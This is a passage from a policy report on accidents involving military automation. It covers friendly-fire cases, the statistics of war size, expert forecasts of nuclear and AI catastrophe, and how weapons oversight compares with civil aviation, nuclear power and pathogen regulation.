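People also attack the wrong targets when software plays little part in identifying them. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members survived. Unnamed sources soon blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* said that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

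The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) reports a source's claim that Kuwaiti forces were on edge because a drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port. But the Kuwaiti pilot who shot down the three jets was apparently close enough to see them, which makes a mistake harder to understand. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* mentions one fighter pilot's suggestion that the attack was deliberate, but finds this hard to believe. No official explanation has settled the matter, though if the shootdown was an error, a person probably made it while able to see the jets.

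It would have a precedent in 1994, when two American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq as Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots' identification friend or foe (IFF) queries had failed, according to The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator failed to reach his command centre and fired without permission. This account comes from the state responsible for the attack. If it is accurate,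 the case closely resembles that of the Vincennes, although the Iranian crew used a much simpler weapon system than Aegis.

Mistakes on the ground were common too. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures on a ridge, one apparently carrying a weapon. The figures were children cutting grass with sickles, and the resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four others.

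These cases show that relying on human judgement instead of automation is not safe either. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties. The Patriot missile system killed one American, while attack aircraft flown by people killed at least ten Marines in one incident at Nasiriyah. But those aircraft also attacked far more often than Patriot did, so the cases do not show that automation would have done better.

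More advanced equipment has not always meant fewer mistakes. In one period in Afghanistan, drones had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of crewed aircraft, although they had excellent cameras and precise weapons. People flew these drones remotely, so the figure does not measure the effect of autonomy. CNA blames the organisation around the drones. In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video reported children in a convoy, but the drone's crew did not pass this on to the soldiers who were deciding whether to attack. The attack killed or wounded 23 civilians.

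The effect of automation is easier to see in the kinds of errors made than in their number. The computers on Vincennes measured the airliner's height correctly when the ship's frightened crew could not. The error at Dhahran was a software error that a human lookout could not have made.

### The missing accident rate

CNA recommends that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. This comparison would settle much of the argument, but it requires the number of accidents and the number of uses, and neither is available for most systems.

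Even with good data, the result depends on what counts as a use. Patriot's two mistaken shots in 2003 were about 17 percent of the 12 engagements Ding counts, but they look negligible compared with the number of coalition flights. An Aegis ship labels tracks whenever it is at sea, and no navy publishes how many it labels or how many of the labels are wrong. By contrast, researchers knew how far early self-driving cars and ordinary cars had driven, so they could report in 2015 that the self-driving cars crashed five times as often, though they were never at fault.

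Secrecy hides accidents as well as uses. The Army's review of the drone strike that killed the six soldiers in Kuwait runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) explains that Congress's researchers count aircraft losses in the Iran war from news reports and official statements because they have no access to classified damage assessments. Their total later reached 81, partly because the losses continued. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) warns that the total could change again because of secrecy and disputes over causes.

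Investigators also decide which accidents count as failures of automation. Ding argues that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process because officers do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page report on Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Sorting accidents by official cause would miss many in which the design contributed.

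The known cases are a skewed sample because deadly errors are more likely to become public than harmless ones. Suppose automated systems make 100 serious errors, of which 10 kill someone, and the public learns of 90 percent of the deadly errors but only 5 percent of the harmless ones. People would hear of 9 deadly errors and 4 or 5 harmless ones, and would conclude that about two thirds of errors kill, when the true share is a tenth. The sample is also skewed by country. Nine of the twelve cases in the table involve American systems and none involves a Chinese one, probably more because of differences in archives, courts and journalism than differences in safety. Ding left out other countries partly because he could not get the interviews and records he needed.

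### What makes an error larger

A rate would still not show how bad the worst accident could be, which depends heavily on whether the same error can happen in many places at once. The pilot over Kuwait could fire only the missiles he carried, but the clock error at Dhahran was also in the software of other Patriot batteries. People can share a mistake too, through the same training or the same false report, but they rarely repeat it as exactly as copies of a program do.

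Shared errors make the worst case worse even when they don't change the average. Suppose each of 100 launchers has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given night, so that one fails on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five fail on the same night is about 0.05 percent. If they all come from one flaw in shared software, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail.

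Some errors can also be undone after they begin. Bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could switch them off again, and commanders could cancel the boarding of the Chinese ship until the first man stepped on deck. A nuclear missile cannot be recalled after launch, and NotPetya's makers could not recall it either. In most of the table's cases, there was a period when someone could easily have stopped the error, and the deaths came after that period ended.

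The victim's relationship with the attacker matters as much as the weapon. Central Command announced the loss of three fighters and thanked Kuwait for its help in the same statement. If a Chinese pilot had fired those missiles, Washington would have had to consider whether a war had begun. Friendly fire on a Tornado or a Super Hornet leads to an inquiry because the two sides trust each other and can compare their records. Adversaries may suspect that a claim of technical failure is a lie, and they cannot compare records to check it.

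None of the twelve cases combined all three of these dangers. NotPetya copied itself and could not be recalled, but the governments it angered responded with public blame and criminal charges. The false nuclear alarms looked like attacks, but the warning systems that raised them could not launch weapons. A shared flaw that caused hundreds of autonomous boats or drones to fire on another nuclear power's ships would combine all three dangers.

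## How large and how likely, compared with other technologies

The deadliest accident involving military automation occurred in 1988, when USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. Other technologies have killed far more people in a single event. The table lists some of their worst accidents alongside the military cases, with commonly used low and high figures.

| Event | Technology | Low figure | High figure |
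|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao dam, China, 1975 | Dams | 26,000 | 230,000 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | Chemicals | 3,787 | 22,000 |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Nuclear power | 30 | 16,000 |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Military automation | 290 | 290 |
| Lion Air Flight 610, 2018 | Civilian automation | 189 | 189 |
| Minab, 2026 | Military automation | 156 | over 170 |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, Soviet Union, 1979 | Biological weapons | 64 | 105 |
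| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Military automation | 28 | 28 |

The Banqiao dam and dozens of smaller ones collapsed after a typhoon. China's official count covers the people who drowned, while the higher figure, from a 1995 Human Rights Watch report, includes later deaths from disease and hunger. For Bhopal, the low figure comes from the state government, and the high figure is the sum of Amnesty International's 2004 estimates of 7,000 deaths within days and 15,000 over the next two decades.

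The estimates for Chernobyl range so widely because most of the deaths they include are predicted. Two workers died in the explosion and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065. Both groups calculated their figures from radiation doses, since nobody can distinguish the extra cancers from the millions that occur anyway.

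Anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials admitted 64 deaths but blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) documented at least 66, and Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, put the toll at 105.

Military automation ranks far below Banqiao and Bhopal in deaths from a single event, but above the anthrax leak. Its rank relative to Chernobyl depends on whether the count includes predicted cancers. NotPetya is not ranked because its known harm was economic.

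The row for biological weapons may understate what an accident with a pathogen can do. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, the worst such accident caused a worldwide epidemic.

### Why past deaths are a poor guide

The Banqiao dam collapsed in August 1975, after standing for more than twenty years without a disaster. A month earlier, anyone who ranked it by its record would have called it safe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to judge future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet, who remarked that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one.

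Past deaths are a very poor guide to the risks of military automation. Armies began using drones that choose their own targets only a few years ago, so rare failures have had little time to appear. The worst outcome would come from a war that an error led to, but no documented error has led to one, so a table of past deaths records that outcome as zero.

Carpenter and colleagues propose filling such gaps with detailed scenarios. The U.S. government already asks insurers to work through scenarios like this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. Under the proposal, one group would write scenarios of AI disasters and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate their likelihood and cost.

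This could reveal dangers nobody had considered, but it cannot make the probabilities accurate. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two groups independent, which should help, but the insurers would still have no past cases to check their estimates against.

### Direct harm and the chance of war

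An automated system can kill people directly or by helping to start a war, so its expected harm has two parts:

expected deaths per year = (incidents per year × deaths per incident) + (yearly chance of a resulting war × deaths in that war)

Suppose military automation causes one incident a year that kills 100 people. A war that would kill 10 million people adds the same number of expected deaths per year if its yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 (10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100).

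| Yearly chance that automation causes such a war | Expected deaths per year from war | Compared with 100 direct deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | One hundredth |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | One tenth |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 times |

A direct toll of 100 deaths a year is high compared with the known cases. The errors on the USS Vincennes, at Dhahran, in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and at Minab killed about 477 people between 1988 and 2026, or 12 a year. Other cases have surely been kept secret. At 12 direct deaths a year, the expected deaths from war equal the direct deaths when the yearly chance of war is about 1 in 800,000.

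Several combinations of events could produce a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. For example, the automated forces of two nuclear powers might clash by accident once every ten years, and each clash might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to such a war.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of such a war is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without one. No war has killed 10 million people since 1945, but 81 years without one are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3.6 percent from all causes. The nuclear false alarms are too few to narrow that range much.

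A sceptic can fairly object that anyone can make a danger look important by multiplying a huge loss by an invented probability. In the example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of automation causing a war is the level below which direct harm would matter more, not an estimate of the actual chance. People who think direct harm is the main problem should therefore be willing to say that the actual chance is lower than that.

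A passage quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how American advisers in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how much risk to accept. The hawks wanted whatever was most likely to force the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep the risk of nuclear catastrophe as low as possible, even if that made success less likely. They couldn't settle the argument without some idea of how small the risk was.

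The second part of the formula can also be negative. Automation that gave leaders better warning, or let them lose a drone instead of a pilot, might prevent more wars than it caused. The relevant figure is how much automation changes the chance of war, and experts disagree even about whether it raises or lowers it.

### Heavy tails

The calculation used a single size of war, but wars vary widely in size. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million by the same data, or about 2,100 times as many. Losses have a heavy tail when rare, very large events like this account for much or most of the total.

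The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described the pattern mathematically in the 1940s. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested his idea on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The larger wars fitted a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−1.53). Adding up these probabilities shows that the chance of a war killing at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−0.53), where 0.53 is the tail exponent.

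With a tail exponent of about 0.5, a war 100 times larger is only about 10 times rarer, because 100^0.5 = 10. The larger wars therefore cause about ten times as many deaths in total. For 1,000 wars that each kill at least 10,000 people, a tail exponent of exactly 0.5 gives:

| Deaths in the war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 million | 900 | 90 million |
| 1 million to 100 million | 90 | 900 million |
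| 100 million to 10 billion | 9 | 9 billion |

The death toll in the last row exceeds the world's population, so the power law must break down at some smaller toll. The expected harm depends largely on the toll at which it does, which cannot be determined from the data.

Clauset writes that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people at random would probably get the average badly wrong. Several decades of military accidents are a small sample from the same kind of distribution.

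Like wars, other kinds of events have heavy tails. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives tail exponents for several kinds of disaster, and *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives them for individual attacks and battles within wars. The last two columns of the table follow from these exponents.

| Kind of event | Tail exponent | An event 100 times larger is rarer by | Total deaths from events 100 times larger |
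|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 0.53 | 11 times | 9 times as many |
| Disasters of all kinds (*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*) | 0.48 | 9 times | 11 times as many |
| Miscellaneous accidents (same source) | 0.81 | 42 times | 2.4 times as many |
| Single events within a war (*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*) | about 1.5 | 1,000 times | One tenth as many |

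The miscellaneous accidents leave out industrial and transport accidents, so they are only a loose guide to chemical plants or nuclear reactors.

The contrast between the first and last rows matters more for military automation. If mistaken attacks resemble other attacks, the many small ones together kill more people than the few large ones, and past cases are a fair guide to the total. Harm from escalation would follow the pattern of whole wars, in which the largest cause most of the harm and past cases are little help in estimating the total.

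### How often very large wars happen

Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. A rough version of the calculation has four steps:

1. A new war between states began every 1.91 years on average, or 0.52 a year.
2. Of the 95 wars, 51 (54 percent) reached 7,061 battle deaths, the size above which the power law fits.
3. The Second World War was about 2,356 times that size, and 2,356^(−0.53) is about 1.6 percent.
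4. Multiplying these gives 0.46 percent a year, or about 37 percent a century.

Clauset's figure, which corresponds to 0.56 percent a year, is somewhat higher, probably because he averaged over many possible values of the exponent. If that is right, automation would need to cause only one in 560 of these wars to reach the 1 in 100,000 in the earlier example.

There have been too few large wars to show whether the world has become safer since 1945, as many people believe. Clauset counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths and found that ten began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. When he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62 percent contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the recent one. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. Nuclear deterrence,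 trade and diplomacy may still have reduced the risk.

An accident could lead to a large war by starting a smaller one that grows. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how battle deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008, and found that most large wars began with moderate fighting and grew. In each further year of a war, the yearly death toll had about a 10 percent chance of roughly doubling and a 1 percent chance of growing tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states were as likely to grow as to shrink, whatever their size.

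This finding supports the idea that a small clash can end in a catastrophe, but the evidence is thinner for wars between states, because only 18 of those in the detailed data lasted more than a year. Clauset and colleagues therefore used the growth pattern of civil wars, multiplied the starting size by 20 and let the intensity change twice as often. This reproduced the historical sizes well, but so did other adjustments. Yearly totals also can't show what happens in the first ten minutes, when automated forces would differ most from human ones.

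The data also cover only battle deaths, leaving out civilians, who would make up most of the dead in a nuclear war. They include only one war between nuclear-armed states, the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan, which stayed small. The power law describes only the size of wars, and none of the 95 wars began with an automated system's error, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such an error is to start one.

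### What forecasters have estimated

Researchers cannot estimate that probability from past wars, so they have asked people for their judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, over the following century. He put it at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. These are one person's judgements, and he meant them as rough orders of magnitude. In a 2024 talk, he said that the risk from nuclear war had risen since he wrote the book.

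From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 percent. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens was 0.8 percent.

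Two years later, the institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), this time using a threshold of 10 million deaths.

| Survey | Event | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
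| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% |

Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe are unstable. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. The smaller catastrophe should be more likely, and the deadline being five years earlier cannot account for the difference. The two panels had different members, which may explain it, but that would mean the estimates depend heavily on who is on the panel. Only 12 nuclear experts answered the 2022 question, and in 2024 the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent.

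Earlier forecasts were often higher. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but their estimate implied an 80 percent chance of that outcome, so it is very weak evidence against the estimate.

The RAND Corporation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024) compared nuclear war, severe pandemics and AI with asteroids, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces RAND's chart of these threats and explains that it shows their relationships qualitatively. The position of an oval on the chart is therefore not a measured probability.

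### How little of this concerns military automation

Hardly any of these forecasts isolate military automation. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm and one that a leader planned for months would both count towards the 5 percent. The "AI" row would include a war that AI started as well as disasters with no military involvement.

Williams and colleagues come closest with a question about "inadvertent" detonations, in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Both groups would triple their forecast of a catastrophe if they knew that such a detonation would happen by 2030. Their answers allow a rough calculation:

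| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2045 if it happens | 15% | 3% |
| Chance of both | 0.195% | 0.003% |
| Expected deaths, at 10 million per catastrophe | 19,500 | 300 |
| Spread over about five years | 3,900 a year | 60 a year |

The experts' answers imply far more deaths a year from escalation than the 100 assumed earlier for direct harm. The superforecasters' answers imply fewer than 100, but more than the 12 a year in the known cases. Whether escalation outweighs direct harm therefore depends on which group's judgement one trusts.

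The calculation is crude because it multiplies medians that may come from different people, and because 10 million deaths is the minimum for a catastrophe. It counts mistakes that people might make without any faulty machine, but omits a clash between automated forces that leaders then escalate deliberately, knowing the facts.

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) covers the use of AI rather than its harm. It asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would make neural networks an essential part of nuclear command and control by 2028. The median chance that this would happen and that the public would find out by 2038 was 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to do it (70 percent against 60) but much less likely to reveal it (15 percent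 against 35). Multiplying that forecaster's figures gives about 10 percent for China and 21 percent for the United States, so the United States ranks higher once secrecy is included.

Recent work has done more to improve the questions than to produce new estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 pilot study examined how far forecasters and experts agree on the probability of nuclear use and, separately, of escalation afterwards. Separating errors from the responses to them would also help in assessing military automation, since the two have different causes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability of extinction and argue that each step from a first failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. By that standard, the shootdowns and false alarms are good evidence that automated systems make dangerous errors, but weak evidence that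 such an error would lead to a war.

### A category of its own or a cause of war

Some lists of global risks omit military automation, while others include it under AI or nuclear war. How lists classify it affects who studies the problem and how large it appears.

One argument for a separate category is that these errors have their own causes. Two sides' machines may react to each other in ways that neither side tested, and specialists in nuclear strategy or civilian AI may not study this. Existing categories can also leave gaps. Grey and Segerie classify autonomous weapons under misuse, which they define as deliberate harm, and treat accidents as a factor that worsens every other risk, though they acknowledge that their categories overlap. A mistake like the one on Vincennes, where nobody intended to kill civilians, fits neither category well.

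Founders Pledge takes the opposing view, arguing that autonomous weapons are a "threat multiplier" that could lead to war between great powers, nuclear war and the dangers of advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly concludes, after workshops with more than 300 participants, that AI risk does not belong to any single domain. It treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that AI can increase all three. If a software fault started a nuclear war, the fault would affect threat and vulnerability, but the number of deaths would depend mostly on the warheads.

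The deaths at Dhahran and on Flight 655 belong in a category for military automation, because they resulted from a weapon system's error or its crew's misuse of it and no larger war followed. For deaths in the millions, automation is better understood as one of several causes of war, because it has no destructive power of its own, except perhaps in very large drone swarms.

### Counting the same war twice

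Treating automation as a cause of war makes it easy to count the same deaths more than once. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over some period is 5 percent, including 0.5 percentage points from wars that begin with an automated system's error, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent, including the same 0.5 points.

- Adding the two risks gives 5 + 2 = 7 percent.
- The correct total is 5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.5 percent, if nothing else overlaps.
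- Adding a third line for military automation gives 7.5 percent, which counts those wars three times.

The error is small here, but it grows with the overlap. If half of the AI risk came from wars, the first total would be one percentage point too high.

A list that includes both "nuclear war" and "AI" will usually count some wars twice, because "nuclear war" describes what kills people and "AI" mostly describes what starts the disaster. Sorting every disaster by just one of these avoids the problem. Sorting by what kills people suits a planner who wants to know how many shelters or hospital beds a country needs, while sorting by what starts the disaster is more useful for deciding which failures to prevent.

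The risk cannot be divided neatly by cause, because a war may need several causes at once. If a false warning leads to war only during a crisis, then either a better warning system or a calmer crisis would prevent it, and either could be credited with the whole benefit. The survey by Williams and colleagues shows such an overlap. The median expert estimated that an "AI risk assessment" would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and that five other policies would each cut it by 9 to 25 percent. The six cuts add up to 94 percent, but the median expert expected all six policies together to cut the risk by only half. The 20 percent is therefore a guess at what one precaution would achieve by itself and doesn't measure AI's share of the danger.

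## How the risk is controlled, compared with other technologies

Governments control the risks of airliners, nuclear power stations and laboratories partly by giving outsiders some power over their operators. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has approved the design, and the airline does not lead the inquiry if one crashes. Armed forces, by contrast, approve their own weapons and usually investigate their own accidents.

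| | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | Dangerous pathogens | Military automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before use | An aviation authority certifies each type of aircraft | The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety makes governments forbid running a plant without a licence | American laboratories must register before they hold listed agents such as anthrax | Forces review their own weapons |
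| Independent investigation | Under the Chicago Convention, the state where a foreign airliner crashes must hold an inquiry, and the state that registered it can take part | No comparable treaty duty; governments sometimes appoint special commissions | No comparable treaty duty | Usually the force involved |
| Sharing of accident reports | NASA collects confidential reports from American crews and publishes them without names | Governments send reports to a database at the International Atomic Energy Agency | American laboratories must report releases; regulators publish totals | Mostly secret |
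| Liability | Airlines owe proven losses of up to about $200,000 per passenger, whether or not they were at fault | The plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, often up to a cap | Mostly ordinary negligence law | Courts rarely hear claims that arise from combat |
| Duty to notify other states | The state where the crash happened must tell the other states concerned | The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | States must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency | A few narrow agreements |

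Aviation has the strictest rules of the three civil fields, and pathogen research has the loosest. Approval by an outside regulator can also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft, one flown by Lion Air in 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

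Regulators grounded every 737 MAX only after the second crash, but the United States kept the plane grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. No outside body could have suspended Patriot after it shot down the Tornado, and it hit an F/A-18 ten days later. Suspending an air defence system during a war might have led to more deaths than it prevented, a risk that grounding an airliner does not carry.

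### Exemptions for armed forces

Many civil safety rules explicitly exclude armed forces. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI so far, excludes systems intended exclusively for military use, as the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* points out. The Act excludes them because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. The Act can cover an image-recognition model when a border agency uses it but not when an army does.

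The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents has a similar gap. It obliges governments to report reactor accidents that could affect another country, but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The five main nuclear powers have said they would report those too. Governments adopted the convention in September 1986, after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about the explosion for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

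When a weapon hits an airliner, civil aviation rules cover the airliner but not the weapon. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, ran an inquiry into Flight 655 alongside the U.S. Navy's. But after Iranian forces shot down Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, the same rules put Iran in charge of the investigation because the aircraft had crashed there.

Forces that investigate themselves can still be candid. The American report on Vincennes and the British report on the Tornado both contain evidence that embarrassed their own services. The greater weakness of self-investigation is that the force decides what to examine and when to publish, as the Pentagon has done with Minab. Outsiders can also investigate if they get access. For example, Congress's auditors produced the clearest account of the failure at Dhahran.

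Courts put little pressure on the makers of military systems. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over Flight 655 against the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, because American law bars claims arising from combat. A 1950 Supreme Court ruling also generally prevents American soldiers from suing their government for injuries connected with their service. A civilian manufacturer whose software caused 290 deaths would face lawsuits, higher insurance costs and lost orders.

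### The military's reasons

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some information from the public. If the Army had published the flight profile that made Patriot classify the Tornado as a missile, an enemy could have designed a missile that did not match it. Forces also need some weapons quickly, and no licence can require a weapon to be harmless. They point out that, unlike civil industries, they already have to follow the law of armed conflict.

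Inspectors with security clearances can read secret files, so secrecy is a weak argument against independent inspection, though it is a good one against publishing everything. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the U.S. Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts keeping water out of a submarine and lets a submarine dive only if the records are complete. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Britain set up a military aviation regulator in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft and the 14 people on board blamed a careless safety review. Both organisations are part of the military, but they can refuse approval to the people who want to operate the equipment.

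Neither is a perfect model for autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons face enemies who change tactics, whereas a hull valve has to withstand water pressure. Engineers can also test the valve far more completely than a program that has to recognise targets.

### Weapon reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. States do not have to publish the results. A weapon can pass a legal review and still be unreliable, because the review checks whether it is lawful rather than whether it is safe.

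The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described the current version as requiring weapons to work as intended, stay within a set area, be stoppable and resist enemy manipulation. According to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use.

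That approval process may have been little used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps no project had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". The directive may also have discouraged people from proposing such weapons. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders treated the original version as a barrier to autonomous systems.

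The directive also exempts from senior review many human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption appears to cover Phalanx and Patriot. Decision support systems such as Maven fall outside the directive. So probably none of the American systems in the fatal cases described earlier would have needed senior review, even if the directive had existed when they entered service.

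President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although Lawfare says the original had a ten-year term. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the policy.

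Gallego warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. But the memorandum also sets safeguards. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing it within 120 days. An annual review could help too, if officials use it to add lessons from accidents as well as to remove obstacles.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon had already changed its priorities in January 2026, when Hegseth released an AI strategy stating that "speed wins". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down unless a statute imposes it. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its requirements.

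The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", Defense One (2026) reports. Anthropic rejected changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on.

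The Pentagon reasonably fears that a supplier could cut off a system during a battle. But the rule also weakens a safeguard that civil industries rely on. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model can warn the Pentagon, but officials with orders to move fast decide whether to stop using it.

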